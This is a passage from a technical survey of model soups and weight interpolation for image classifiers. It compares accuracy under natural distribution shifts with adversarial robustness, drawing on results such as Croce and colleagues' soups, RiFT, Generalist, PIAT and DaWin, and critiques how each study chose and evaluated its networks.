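The soup's mean accuracy is more than 3 points higher than that of nominal training (55.84%) or adversarial training (56.09%). Its clean accuracy is only 0.15 points below the nominal network's, and it is more accurate than that network on every variant, by 6.3 points on ImageNet-A, 5.9 on ImageNet-R and 5.4 on Sketch.

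It is hard to say how much of this comes from averaging. The nominal network in the comparison was trained from scratch for 300 epochs, whereas the nominal ingredient had 400 epochs in all and started from a robust network, so it may have been better on ImageNet-A even before averaging. Croce and colleagues show the accuracy of their ingredients only in a plot, measured on the images they used for selection. In that plot, the best soups beat all the individual networks on every test set except ImageNet, but the comparison favours the soups because they were the best of 460 candidates on the same images.

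AdvProp beats the four-network soup by 0.7 points, even though it was not tuned on labelled images from the variants. The soup of two classification tokens does better still, at 61.23%, but Rebuffi and colleagues chose its mixing weight on the test sets. Both methods required training on clean and attacked images together. The four-network soup avoids this, which matters mainly to someone who already has an adversarially trained network.

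The ensemble's narrow lead comes from Conflict Stimuli. On the other seven test sets, the soup averages 62.45% and the ensemble 60.59%, and the ensemble needs four times as many forward passes. But Croce and colleagues tuned only the soup's weights. Their ensemble gives all four networks equal weight, and three of them are adversarially trained, which explains its poor result on ImageNet-A. When Rebuffi and colleagues tuned both sets of weights for the two-token network, the ensemble had the higher mean.

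The average is also a weak basis for choosing a soup. The runner-up has almost the same mean on the full test sets, 59.48%, but scores 3.3 points lower on ImageNet-A and 2.7 points higher on Conflict Stimuli. Anyone who cares more about one kind of shift than another should weight the test sets accordingly before choosing.

### What the labelled images contribute

Choosing a separate soup for each test set raises the mean to 64.24%. This score averages the results of eight choices, each tested only on the dataset it was chosen for, so no single network achieves it. Each baseline is a single classifier tested on all eight datasets. Croce and colleagues put the score in brackets in their table.

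A fairer comparison would let the baselines benefit from the labels too. Someone with labelled images from each shift could simply pick the best existing network for it. The middle column below does this with the networks that Croce and colleagues list as baselines:

| Test set | Best existing network | Soup chosen for the test set | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | 83.39% (AdvProp) | 82.29% | −1.10 |
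| ReaL | 88.06% (AdvProp) | 87.89% | −0.17 |
| V2 | 73.17% (AdvProp) | 71.95% | −1.22 |
| ImageNet-A | 37.92% (masked autoencoder) | 38.27% | +0.35 |
| ImageNet-C | 70.39% (AdvProp) | 69.34% | −1.05 |
| ImageNet-R | 55.76% (adversarial) | 56.39% | +0.63 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.11% (adversarial) | 40.73% | +0.62 |
| Conflict Stimuli | 59.45% (adversarial) | 67.03% | +7.58 |
| Mean | 63.53% | 64.24% | +0.71 |

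The 4-point lead over AdvProp shrinks to 0.7 points, and the remaining lead comes entirely from Conflict Stimuli. On the other seven test sets, the best existing networks average 64.11% and the soups 63.84%. The middle column is slightly optimistic because its winners are chosen by their scores on the full test sets, but 1,000 images would be enough to make most of these choices, and the close ones make little difference.

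The nominal and the adversarially trained network each average about 56%, but choosing the better of the two for each shift gives 61.15%. So more than half of the improvement from 56% to 64% comes from knowing which shift one faces, and the soups add about 3 points.

Croce and colleagues describe soups as very effective on stronger shifts such as ImageNet-R and Conflict Stimuli, which is generous for ImageNet-R, where the gain over adversarial training is 0.6 points. The gain on Conflict Stimuli is large, and it is the best evidence in this experiment that averaging weights offers more than convenience. A soup can be more accurate than the best of its four ingredients, while choosing among them at random can never have a higher expected accuracy than the best one. A soup can also use negative weights, which have no counterpart in a random choice.

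Croce and colleagues chose the Conflict Stimuli soup on the same 1,280 images they tested it on, which makes its score less reliable. But the 7.6-point gain is too large to be explained by choosing the luckiest of 460 soups, since the standard error of an accuracy measured on 1,280 images is about 1.3 points. A separate test with held-out images also supports this. For the other datasets, the overlap is at most modest. The selection images make up 2% of the ImageNet test set and 13% of ImageNet-A.

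### How few images are enough

In that test, Croce and colleagues set aside 500 of the selection images for evaluation. From the rest they drew between 10 and 500 images, or up to 780 for Conflict Stimuli, picked the soup that did best on those, and measured its accuracy on the 500 held-out images. They repeated this 50 times for each sample size on ImageNet, ImageNet-A, Sketch and Conflict Stimuli.

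Soups chosen with about 100 images were already close to the best accuracy on the held-out set and varied little from one draw of images to the next. On Conflict Stimuli, the plotted averages stay above 60%, which is higher than the adversarially trained network's score.

A sample of 100 images is enough to choose a good soup from the 460, but not to identify the best one. If two soups differ in correctness on a tenth of the images, the difference between their accuracies on a sample of 100 has a standard error of about 3 points. The sample can still rule out the many bad soups, and several of those that remain are about equally good. On the full test sets, the best soups for each dataset had a mean accuracy of 64.24%, compared with 64.16% for the second-best and 63.93% for the third-best.

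Some noise remains even with 1,000 images. The soup chosen for ImageNet scores 82.29% on ImageNet, 0.2 points lower than the single soup chosen for all eight datasets.

With so few labels, adjusting three numbers is a sensible alternative to fine-tuning. A hundred images cover at most a tenth of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they offer little to train a classifier on. Croce and colleagues did not compare the two methods, but *Self-Soupervision* did in a related setting. It describes soups of six networks trained without labels, five of them on images from the task at hand. These soups classify an image by its nearest labelled neighbours. On everyday photographs, learning the six mixing weights gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning a whole network when there were fewer than 500 training images.

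### Which ingredients each shift needs

In the five best soups for each of ImageNet, ReaL, V2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, the nominal network has a weight of 0.8 or 1. In those for ImageNet-R, Sketch and Conflict Stimuli, the ℓ∞-robust network has the largest role. This matches how nominal and adversarial training compare on these test sets. In the single soup chosen for all eight test sets, the nominal and ℓ∞-robust networks have similar positive weights.

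Some of the robust networks contribute even when the nominal one has the largest weight. When the nominal weight is 1, the other three weights must sum to zero, so a robust network can only have a positive weight if another has a negative one. When the nominal weight is 0.8 and θ∞ has the remaining 0.2, the soup is the same as WiSE-FT with the robust network as its starting point. The gain might then come from averaging with an earlier checkpoint, as it does in ordinary fine-tuning, and have little to do with adversarial robustness. The experiment doesn't include a soup of only nominal networks, which would separate the two explanations.

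On Conflict Stimuli, the five best soups all give the nominal network a weight of −0.4. In the formula above, this means moving from θ∞ in the direction opposite to nominal fine-tuning, by 40% of the distance fine-tuning covered. Croce and colleagues suggest that the negative weight reduces the nominal network's bias towards texture and strengthens the attention to shape that adversarial training already produces.

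This hypothesis fits the direction of the effect, but they did not test it further. Burgert and colleagues found confounds in these images, so a soup that had learned to ignore backgrounds or colour would also score well. Testing the same soup on images with only the texture or only the local shape removed would help decide between these explanations.

The value of −0.4 was also the lowest that Croce and colleagues tried. The best candidates all lie at this edge of the grid, so the method might do better than 67.03% on Conflict Stimuli with a lower value.

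### Corruption types and smaller budgets

Croce and colleagues also looked for the best soups for each of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in ImageNet-C. The weights varied a good deal. As the corruption became more severe, weight shifted from the nominal network to the ℓ1-robust network for pixelation and to the ℓ∞-robust network for JPEG compression.

They had expected something like this because different corruptions might resemble the perturbations that different norms allow. The two examples plausibly fit that explanation. Pixelation leaves flat areas almost unchanged but can alter colour values near edges a lot, like an ℓ1 attack. JPEG compression tends to spread smaller errors more widely, which is closer to an ℓ∞ attack. No one has checked whether the same reasoning predicts the best ingredient for the other 13 corruption types.

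Croce and colleagues suggest that treating each combination of corruption type and severity as a separate dataset could improve on the 69.34% they got with one soup for all of ImageNet-C, but they do not report by how much. This would take more labels, about 7,500 at 100 images for each of the 75 combinations. Someone would also have to know which corruption had affected an image before choosing its soup.

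In the appendix to *Seasoning Model Soups* (2023), they tested whether weaker adversarial training makes better ingredients. They fine-tuned new robust networks for one epoch with about half or a quarter of the original budgets and kept the nominal network unchanged:

| Budget of the robust networks | Single soup, mean | Soup per test set, mean | V2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Conflict Stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
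| Full | 59.46% | 64.24% | 71.95% | 69.34% | 56.39% | 67.03% |
| Half | 59.10% | 62.83% | 72.34% | 69.44% | 53.80% | 62.19% |
| Quarter | 59.01% | 62.59% | 72.21% | 69.49% | 54.00% | 59.22% |

The columns for individual datasets show the soup chosen for each. Smaller budgets help slightly on V2 and hardly at all on ImageNet-C, and they do several points worse on Conflict Stimuli. By contrast, Kireev and colleagues found that a smaller budget helped single networks a lot on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A likely reason is that a soup can already reduce the influence of adversarial training by giving the robust networks less weight. Making a soup more robust than its weakly robust ingredients requires extrapolation, which is less certain to work.

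Croce and colleagues suggest including networks trained with different budgets for the same norm. But each additional network adds another weight to the grid, so the number of combinations grows quickly.

### The missing robust accuracy

Croce and colleagues measured accuracy under attack for soups that trade robustness in one norm for robustness in another, and natural-shift accuracy for soups chosen on the variants, but they did not measure both for the same soups. Their results therefore do not trace a frontier between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural shifts.

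The composition of the soups suggests what such a measurement might find. Those for V2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C are mostly nominal and probably have little resistance to attacks. The two-token soup with the highest mean over the variants had almost none. On ImageNet-R and Sketch, the best soups rely mainly on θ∞ and may keep much of its robustness. The soup for Conflict Stimuli moves away from the nominal network, which could make it even more robust than θ∞, or less robust if it goes too far. The robustness of the single soup, which gives both networks similar weights, is the hardest to guess.

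If this is right, whether the two kinds of robustness conflict depends on the type of natural shift. Models that resist attacks better would be less accurate on new photographs and corrupted images, but more accurate on sketches and images with misleading textures, at least up to a point.

More attack resistance does not reliably help even on the second group. In the appendix, networks trained jointly against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks average 51.36% with MAX and 52.75% with SAT, lower than the 56.09% for ℓ∞ training alone. On ImageNet-R they score 47.94% and 49.89%, compared with 55.76%. Croce and colleagues attribute this mostly to low clean accuracy, which is 72.08% for MAX and 73.76% for SAT. These networks contain no nominal ingredient, so their low scores are weak evidence about whether averaging is better than joint training under natural shifts.

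Filling the gap would take a reasonable amount of compute. Attacking all 460 soups with 40 gradient steps on 1,000 images each would require about 18 million gradient computations, roughly as many as 14 epochs of nominal training on ImageNet. Training the nominal ingredient alone took 100 epochs.

### Later searches with labels

Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, replaced the fixed grid with a short search. They started from a pre-trained CLIP ViT-B/32 with weights ω_P and two versions of it that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet. The search considers each fine-tuned network and their average, and moves each candidate ω towards or away from the pre-trained network:

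ω + λ(ω_P − ω).

It tries eight values of λ from −0.8 to 0.8 and keeps a move if accuracy on labelled images improves. It then adds the average of the three resulting candidates and repeats the process with steps of at most 0.04. In all, it evaluates about 60 networks. Buades and Lisani used a fifth of the images from one shift to guide the search and tested on the rest, so their selection and test images never overlap. Model Stock, their strongest baseline, sets the mixing weights from the angles between task vectors and uses no images:

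| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketch | Mean of the three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 63.34% | 31.78% | 67.72% | 42.23% | 47.24% |
| Average of the two fine-tuned | 78.97% | 25.95% | 61.33% | 43.45% | 43.58% |
| Model Stock | 79.67% | 32.39% | 67.10% | 47.06% | 48.85% |
| Search guided by ImageNet-A | 76.35% | 35.71% | 71.50% | 48.28% | 51.83% |
| Search guided by ImageNet-R | 71.31% | 35.80% | 71.50% | 46.78% | 51.36% |
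| Search guided by Sketch | 77.21% | 35.71% | 71.33% | 48.70% | 51.91% |

With CLIP, a soup chosen for one shift also did well on the other two, because all three benefit from moving back towards the pre-trained network. This differs from the four-network soups, where a mostly nominal mix works best on ImageNet-A and a mostly robust one on ImageNet-R. Whether a soup transfers between shifts seems to depend on its ingredients as much as on the shifts.

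Selecting on shifted images alone risks losing accuracy on ordinary images. The search guided by ImageNet-R matched the accuracy of the search guided by ImageNet-A on ImageNet-R but scored 5 points lower on ImageNet. Its selection set contained no ordinary images, so nothing penalized that loss, and including some would probably have prevented it.

The comparison is again unequal, since none of the baselines used labels from the shifts. The obvious baseline would be WiSE-FT with a mixing weight tuned on the same images, but Buades and Lisani do not report it. Tuning that weight alone might produce much of their gain.

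### Choosing weights without labels

Croce and colleagues left selection without labels to future work. Most later methods rely on entropy, a measure of how spread out a network's predicted probabilities are:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c, summed over the classes c.

The entropy of a network's prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. *AdaMerging* (2023) used gradient descent to adjust the mixing weights so as to lower the average entropy on unlabelled test images. It combined networks that each specialised in a different task, using one set of mixing weights for all the tasks.

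Oh, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DaWin*, chose a separate mix for each image. With a zero-shot CLIP network θ₀ and a fine-tuned one θ₁, the weight of the fine-tuned network for image x is

w(x) = exp(−H₁(x)) / [exp(−H₀(x)) + exp(−H₁(x))],

where H₀ and H₁ are the entropies of the two networks' predictions. If the entropies are 2 and 1, the fine-tuned network gets a weight of 0.73. Building a new soup for every image would be slow, so they group the images by w(x) and make one soup per group. Two to five groups were enough on ImageNet and its variants.

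For CLIP ViT-B/32, WiSE-FT with a single weight chosen on ordinary ImageNet images averaged 51.0% accuracy over the five shifts. Using all of each shift's test labels to choose the best weight for that shift raised the average to 55.0%. DaWin recovered most of that gain without labels from the shifts, reaching 54.4%, but scored 0.4 points lower than WiSE-FT on ImageNet.

The improvement held for larger networks. DaWin averaged 66.9% with ViT-B/16 and 76.0% with ViT-L/14, compared with 64.2% and 73.2% for WiSE-FT. Under shift, it also beat an ensemble that averaged the two networks' outputs using the same weights w(x), by 0.9 to 2.0 points depending on the network. However, DaWin has to run both original networks on each image before it runs the soup. Its default version also adjusts w(x) using all the test images at once, which is not possible when images arrive one at a time.

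*The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) applies a similar rule to medical images from changing sources. It computes each network's average entropy on a batch of unlabelled images, then builds one soup for that batch, giving more weight to the more confident networks.

*Self-Soupervision* chooses soup weights for networks that have no classifier by finding the weights that make nearest-neighbour predictions least uncertain. The result was about as accurate as choosing the weights with labels. Unlabelled images helped more when they were used to train the ingredients than when they were used to choose the weights. Training on unlabelled corrupted images from ImageNet-C before fine-tuning on ImageNet raised a soup's accuracy on other ImageNet-C images from 32.3% to 35.7%. Soups made from Franca, a newer pre-trained vision transformer, also outperformed their ingredients.

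*Model soups need only one ingredient* describes a method that sets the weights without using any images. It splits each layer's task vector into strong and weak directions, then computes a weight for each part from how the size of the change is distributed among the directions. The method raised average accuracy on five natural shifts from 36.7% to 42.8% for the CLIP checkpoint that was weakest under such shifts, but by only 0.2 points for the strongest. It also improved results for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network.

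These results make it likely that choosing mixing weights after training is useful for newer networks too. The experiments with CLIP, ConvNeXt and Franca did not include an adversarially trained ingredient, so they don't show what one would add.

Adding one would also create a problem for the methods based on entropy. An attack on a nominal network can leave it confident in a wrong answer. If the attacked image gives that network an entropy of 0.1 and the robust network an entropy of 3, DaWin's formula assigns 95% of the weight to the fooled nominal network. An attacker who knows the rule could aim for this outcome, as the attack on Robust CurveMoE does when it steers images to the wrong expert. A fixed soup chosen with 100 labelled images avoids this weakness because its weights do not depend on the image under attack.

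## Improving an adversarially trained network by fine-tuning and interpolating back

Interpolation can also raise the clean accuracy of a single adversarially trained network while keeping its robust accuracy the same. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called RiFT. The method finds a layer whose weights matter little for robustness, fine-tunes only that layer on clean images, and then averages the old and new weights, as WiSE-FT does with CLIP.

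### Choosing a layer

Let R(θ) be the total loss on the training images under attack, which is the quantity that adversarial training minimizes. The criticality of layer i is the most that R can rise when its weights θ⁽ⁱ⁾ change by a limited amount:

C(i) = max over e of R(θ + e) − R(θ), where e is zero outside layer i and ‖e‖ ≤ ρ‖θ⁽ⁱ⁾‖.

Zhu and colleagues use the Euclidean norm and ρ = 0.1, so the change can be at most a tenth as long as the layer's weight vector. Because this limit scales with the layer, they can compare scores across layers of different sizes.

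To approximate C(i), the method attacks the images once, using the original network, and keeps those perturbations fixed while gradient ascent adjusts the layer's weights to raise the loss. Computing C(i) exactly would require a new attack after every change to the weights.

The layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 differed greatly in how much changing them reduced robustness. The worst change found in one middle layer raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. In a late layer, the worst change raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, nearly all the robustness the network had.

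The paper proves that fine-tuning a layer within the limit cannot raise the robust loss by more than C(i). This follows directly from the definition of C(i) as the worst change within the limit. The bound does not guarantee anything for RiFT in practice, because the fine-tuning can exceed the limit and because fixed perturbations can underestimate C(i). C(i) is better understood as a rule of thumb for picking a layer.

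### Fine-tuning and going part of the way back

Zhu and colleagues fine-tune only the least critical layer on clean images for 10 epochs, at a low learning rate of 0.001. They then take a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned parameters, with weight w on the fine-tuned ones. They try w in steps of 0.05 and keep the network with the highest clean accuracy among those whose robust accuracy is at most 0.1 points below the original network's.

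They tested RiFT on three datasets, each with a corrupted version for measuring accuracy under shift. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 of ImageNet's classes at a resolution of 64 × 64. The attack was ten steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Here are the scores before and after RiFT:

| Dataset | Network | Clean | Corrupted | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 81.46% → 83.44% | 73.56% → 75.69% | 53.63% → 53.65% |
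| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 84.23% → 85.41% | 75.37% → 77.15% | 55.31% → 55.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.41% → 87.89% | 78.75% → 79.31% | 55.40% → 55.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 57.10% → 58.74% | 46.43% → 48.06% | 30.15% → 30.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 58.67% → 60.88% | 48.24% → 49.97% | 30.50% → 30.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10 | 62.35% → 64.56% | 50.61% → 52.69% | 31.66% → 31.64% |
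| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 49.10% → 50.61% | 27.68% → 28.73% | 23.28% → 23.34% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 50.96% → 52.54% | 27.91% → 30.07% | 24.27% → 24.37% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.78% → 55.31% | 31.81% → 33.86% | 26.07% → 26.17% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 1.7 points on both clean and corrupted images, so there is no sign of a benefit under corruption beyond the gain on clean images. Kireev and colleagues found on CIFAR-10-C that training with a smaller attack budget from the start helps much more with corruptions, though such a network would presumably be much less robust to attacks at 8/255.

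RiFT also improved networks trained with four more elaborate kinds of adversarial training, but sometimes by less. One was TRADES, which penalizes a network for giving different outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. RiFT raised the clean accuracy of TRADES networks by only about 0.3 points on both CIFAR datasets. The largest gain was 2.80 points, for a method called SCORE on CIFAR-100.

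All of these networks are convolutional. *SAFER* (2025) describes RiFT's way of choosing layers as less effective for vision transformers, which most of the ImageNet soups above use.

### What interpolation adds

Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned other parts of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Layers fine-tuned | Clean | Corrupted | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 73.56% | 53.63% |
| Least critical | 83.44% | 75.69% | 53.65% |
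| Two least critical | 83.41% | 75.61% | 52.47% |
| Five least critical | 83.70% | 75.82% | 52.35% |
| A highly critical one | 83.36% | 75.42% | 52.48% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 75.16% | 52.75% |
| All | 83.56% | 75.48% | 52.66% |

Clean accuracy hardly depends on which layers are fine-tuned. Choosing the least critical layer seems to preserve about one point of robust accuracy, but the comparison is uneven because the row for that layer repeats the final RiFT result, after interpolation. The other networks cannot have gone through the same selection, since w = 0 always satisfies the rule and would have kept their robust accuracy at 53.63%. Some of the one-point advantage may therefore come from interpolation rather than the choice of layer.

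In the paper's plots of the interpolation paths, only the path for the least critical layer preserved robustness on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy rose by about 0.3 points along the first part of that path. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning a highly critical layer could also improve both scores.

The tables omit the fine-tuned network at w = 1, so they do not show how much interpolation adds to fine-tuning alone. The chosen w was generally between 0.6 and 0.9, which means that the fully fine-tuned network either lost too much robustness or had lower clean accuracy than an interpolated network. Fine-tuning for less time might work as well. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine Tuning* (2025), which covers 231 models, reports that robustness improves together with accuracy, peaks within the first three epochs and then declines. With interpolation, one can look for such a peak after fine-tuning without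 having saved the intermediate checkpoints.

Fine-tuning all the layers gained 2.1 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.0 point of robust accuracy. *Generalist* (Wang and Wang, 2023) reports 93.04% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy for a nominal ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. If robust accuracy fell linearly as clean accuracy rose from the adversarially trained network's level to that one's, the same gain would lose almost 10 points of robust accuracy. So even without a careful choice of layer, fine-tuning can gain the first two points of clean accuracy with little loss of robustness.

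### Whether the improvement is free

The RiFT results show how much clean accuracy can rise when the network is selected to keep robust accuracy nearly constant. The nearly constant robust accuracy is therefore not a separate finding. On the two CIFAR datasets, robust accuracy changes by at most 8 of 10,000 test images, too few to support the suggestion that RiFT slightly improves robustness.

Zhu and colleagues also used the test images for every choice. They picked the adversarially trained checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set and the fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy on it, then chose w using both scores. They used the same attack for adversarial training, choosing w, and reporting the results.

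Picking the best of about 20 neighbouring networks probably doesn't explain the larger gains in clean accuracy, which are 1.5 to 2.5 points. Each score is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation below 0.20 points between runs, and picking the best network should add only a few tenths of a point. The gains of 0.48 points for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 for TRADES are much less certain.

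The robustness results could change under a stronger attack. Zhu and colleagues say that RiFT also works under AutoAttack but give no numbers. In Wang and Wang's tests, replacing 20 steps of projected gradient descent with AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training by 3.9 points and that of TRADES by 6.1. Two networks that look equally robust under the weaker attack can therefore differ by about 2 points under AutoAttack, roughly as much as RiFT's whole gain in clean accuracy.

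RiFT recovers only a small part of the accuracy lost through adversarial training. Measured against the nominal ResNet-18 of Wang and Wang, it recovers 2.0 of the 11.6 points lost on CIFAR-10. For the WideResNet, Zhu and colleagues put nominal accuracy at around 95%, so RiFT recovers about 0.5 of 7.6 points. That gap leaves plenty of room for improvement, which counts against their suggestion that the gain is small because there was little accuracy to recover.

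### Mixing two learners during training

Wang and Wang recover more by averaging throughout training. Generalist trains two networks of the same architecture side by side, a nominal learner θₙ on clean images and a robust learner θᵣ on attacked ones. After each update, it adds a little of both to a third set of weights:

θ_g ← 0.999·θ_g + 0.001·[γθᵣ + (1 − γ)θₙ].

From epoch 75 on, both learners restart from θ_g every five epochs. The final result is the single network θ_g.

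Generalist's best schedule keeps γ at 1 until epoch 80 and then lowers it steadily to 0 at epoch 120. When the learners first restart, at epoch 75, θ_g is therefore a running average of the robust learner alone, and the restart discards everything the nominal learner has learned. From then on, the nominal learner restarts every five epochs from a robust network and trains on clean images. With this schedule, Generalist never averages separately trained networks. About ten times in a row, it briefly fine-tunes copies of a shared robust checkpoint and averages them, as Croce and colleagues do to make their soups.

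Here are some of the results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255:

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet-32-10, clean | WideResNet-32-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 93.04% | 0.00% | 93.30% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 84.32% | 44.37% | 87.32% | 46.11% |
| Clean and attacked images, equal weight | 87.84% | 40.06% | 89.27% | 44.81% |
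| TRADES, penalty weight 6 | 83.91% | 48.20% | 85.11% | 52.19% |
| Generalist | 89.09% | 46.07% | 91.03% | 52.91% |

With the ResNet-18, Generalist recovers 4.8 of the 8.7 points of clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, and it is slightly more robust than the adversarially trained network. It also beats joint training on both clean accuracy and robustness. When Wang and Wang lowered the penalty in TRADES until clean accuracy reached 89.91%, accuracy under AutoPGD fell to 30.20%. A Generalist network with 89.11% clean accuracy scored 46.12% under the same attack. These differences are much larger than the variation between runs, which was below 0.5 points for Generalist.

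The WideResNet's remaining gap is probably larger than it appears in the table. The gap is 2.3 points relative to the nominal network listed in the table, but about 4 points relative to the 95% that Zhu and colleagues give for a similar architecture. Wang and Wang also chose the best checkpoint by its clean accuracy and accuracy under projected gradient descent on the test set. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they then reported results under a stronger attack.

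It is less clear how much of the gain comes from combining two objectives, because the formula for θ_g is also a running average over training steps, which can improve robustness in ordinary adversarial training. The comparison does not include a jointly trained network with the same running average, so it does not separate the two effects.

Wang and Wang prove an upper bound on the error of θ_g that falls as the two learners improve, but they assume that the loss is a convex function of the weights. If the loss were convex, a weighted average of any two networks would have a loss no higher than the same weighted average of their losses. In practice, averaging separately trained networks can produce a much higher loss.

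The advantage is smaller on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the Generalist ResNet-18 had 62.97% clean and 23.96% robust accuracy, compared with 60.10% and 23.87% for adversarial training. The 23.87% figure must be too high, since one of AutoAttack's attacks alone lowered that network's accuracy to 21.98%.

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to ImageNet at ε = 4/255. On a sample of 5,000 images, a ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy from 34.96% to 35.88%. Nominal training of the same architecture gave 76.7% clean accuracy in the AdvProp experiments, so nearly nine tenths of the clean-accuracy gap remains.

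They also tested the networks on CIFAR images with the most severe corruptions. For the ResNet-18, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 75.20% with adversarial training and 77.67% with Generalist. On CIFAR-100-C, it was 41.44% and 48.51%. The comparison includes neither a nominal network nor one trained with a small budget, so it doesn't show whether Generalist is a good choice when corruptions are the only concern.

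A version with a third learner, trained against ℓ2 attacks, scored 0.1 to 0.6 points higher on the corrupted images. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the extra learner, but most of them are within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the third learner raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 58.11% to 63.40% and lowered it under ℓ∞ attacks from 46.07% to 43.23%.

There are two reasons to be cautious about their comparisons with other defences against attacks in several norms. Their "union" score averages the accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, rather than measuring the share of images classified correctly under both. Their E-AT network, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, has 34.98% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, whereas Croce and Hein reached 44.3% by fine-tuning a robust network with E-AT for three epochs.

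### Averaging successive epochs

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, average the weights of a single adversarial training run. Their method, PIAT, aims to prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. At the end of epoch t, it replaces the current weights θₜ with

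θ′ₜ = λθ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)θₜ, where λ = (t + 1)/(t + 10),

and the next epoch starts from θ′ₜ.

Since each epoch starts from the previous average, θₜ equals θ′ₜ₋₁ plus the change uₜ made during the epoch. Substituting this gives

θ′ₜ = θ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)uₜ.

PIAT keeps a shrinking fraction of each epoch's movement, from 82% in the first epoch to 7% in the 120th. This resembles lowering the learning rate, but it reduces the net movement of a whole epoch and leaves the individual steps at full size. Liu and colleagues compared the schedule with fixed values of λ and found that small values worked better early in training, while large ones prevented overfitting later.

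For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training had 46.33% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 41.36% at the end of training. PIAT, combined with a penalty for different outputs on clean and attacked images, had 48.80% and 47.97%. Its clean accuracy at the end of training was 82.84%, 2.8 points lower than with ordinary adversarial training.

Without the penalty, PIAT's benefit varied widely. For a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, PIAT raised robust accuracy from 47.78% to 48.35% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.87% to 85.56%. On CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy from 23.99% to 29.47% and clean accuracy from 59.30% to 60.09%. Since PIAT has no nominal learner, the CIFAR-100 result supports the suspicion that some of Generalist's advantage comes from averaging over time.

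Liu and colleagues also adversarially trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 after pre-training it on ImageNet. Adding PIAT to an existing method for transformers raised clean accuracy from 84.64% to 87.83% and robust accuracy from 49.67% to 52.27%. They did not test natural shifts.

### Changing the balance after training

RiFT, Generalist and PIAT each return one network, but they optimize different things. RiFT raises clean accuracy at a fixed level of robustness. Generalist trains for both clean accuracy and robustness, and the schedule for γ sets the balance between them. PIAT lowers the loss on attacked images, so any gain in clean accuracy is a side effect.

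Only RiFT leaves a mixing weight that can be changed after training. Zhu and colleagues' released code measures clean and robust accuracy along the path and lets the user pick a point. Storing both ends takes little space because they differ in only one layer. But the range of trade-offs is narrow, since even fine-tuning every layer of the ResNet-18 added only about two points of clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues' soups cover a much wider range because their nominal end has lost most of its robustness.

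Changing the balance in Generalist requires another training run with a different schedule or different learning rates. One could instead save the two learners just before a restart and average them in other proportions. This might well work because the learners had the same weights five epochs earlier, but Wang and Wang did not test it. With PIAT, changing the mix of successive epochs would mostly change how much training the network reflects.

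Huang (2023), in the MIT master's thesis *Adversarial Learned Soups*, stays closer to ordinary soups, fine-tuning adversarially trained models and averaging the resulting checkpoints. Huang reports a better balance of clean and robust accuracy. The thesis then replaces grid search over the mixing weights with adversarial training of those weights, which in some cases gave a more robust model. Adversarial training favours robustness because its loss covers only attacked images. Targeting a particular balance would require adding a loss term for clean images and retraining the mixing weights whenever the target changes. This should still take much less compute than retraining the networks, because each checkpoint has only one mixing weight.

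## Merging normally and adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models

CLIP is a convenient starting point for soups of nominal and robust networks. All fine-tuned versions of a given CLIP model start from the same pretrained weights, so people can average them even if they trained them independently. The CLIP soups described so far had no adversarially trained ingredient, and adding one requires first making CLIP robust.

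### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

As a zero-shot classifier, CLIP turns an image x into a vector with its image encoder φ, and the caption tₖ for each class into another with its text encoder ψ. It picks the class with the highest cosine similarity

fₖ(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)).

With fixed captions, CLIP is an ordinary image classifier, so the usual adversarial attacks work on it. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet for a CLIP ViT-L/14 at ε = 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

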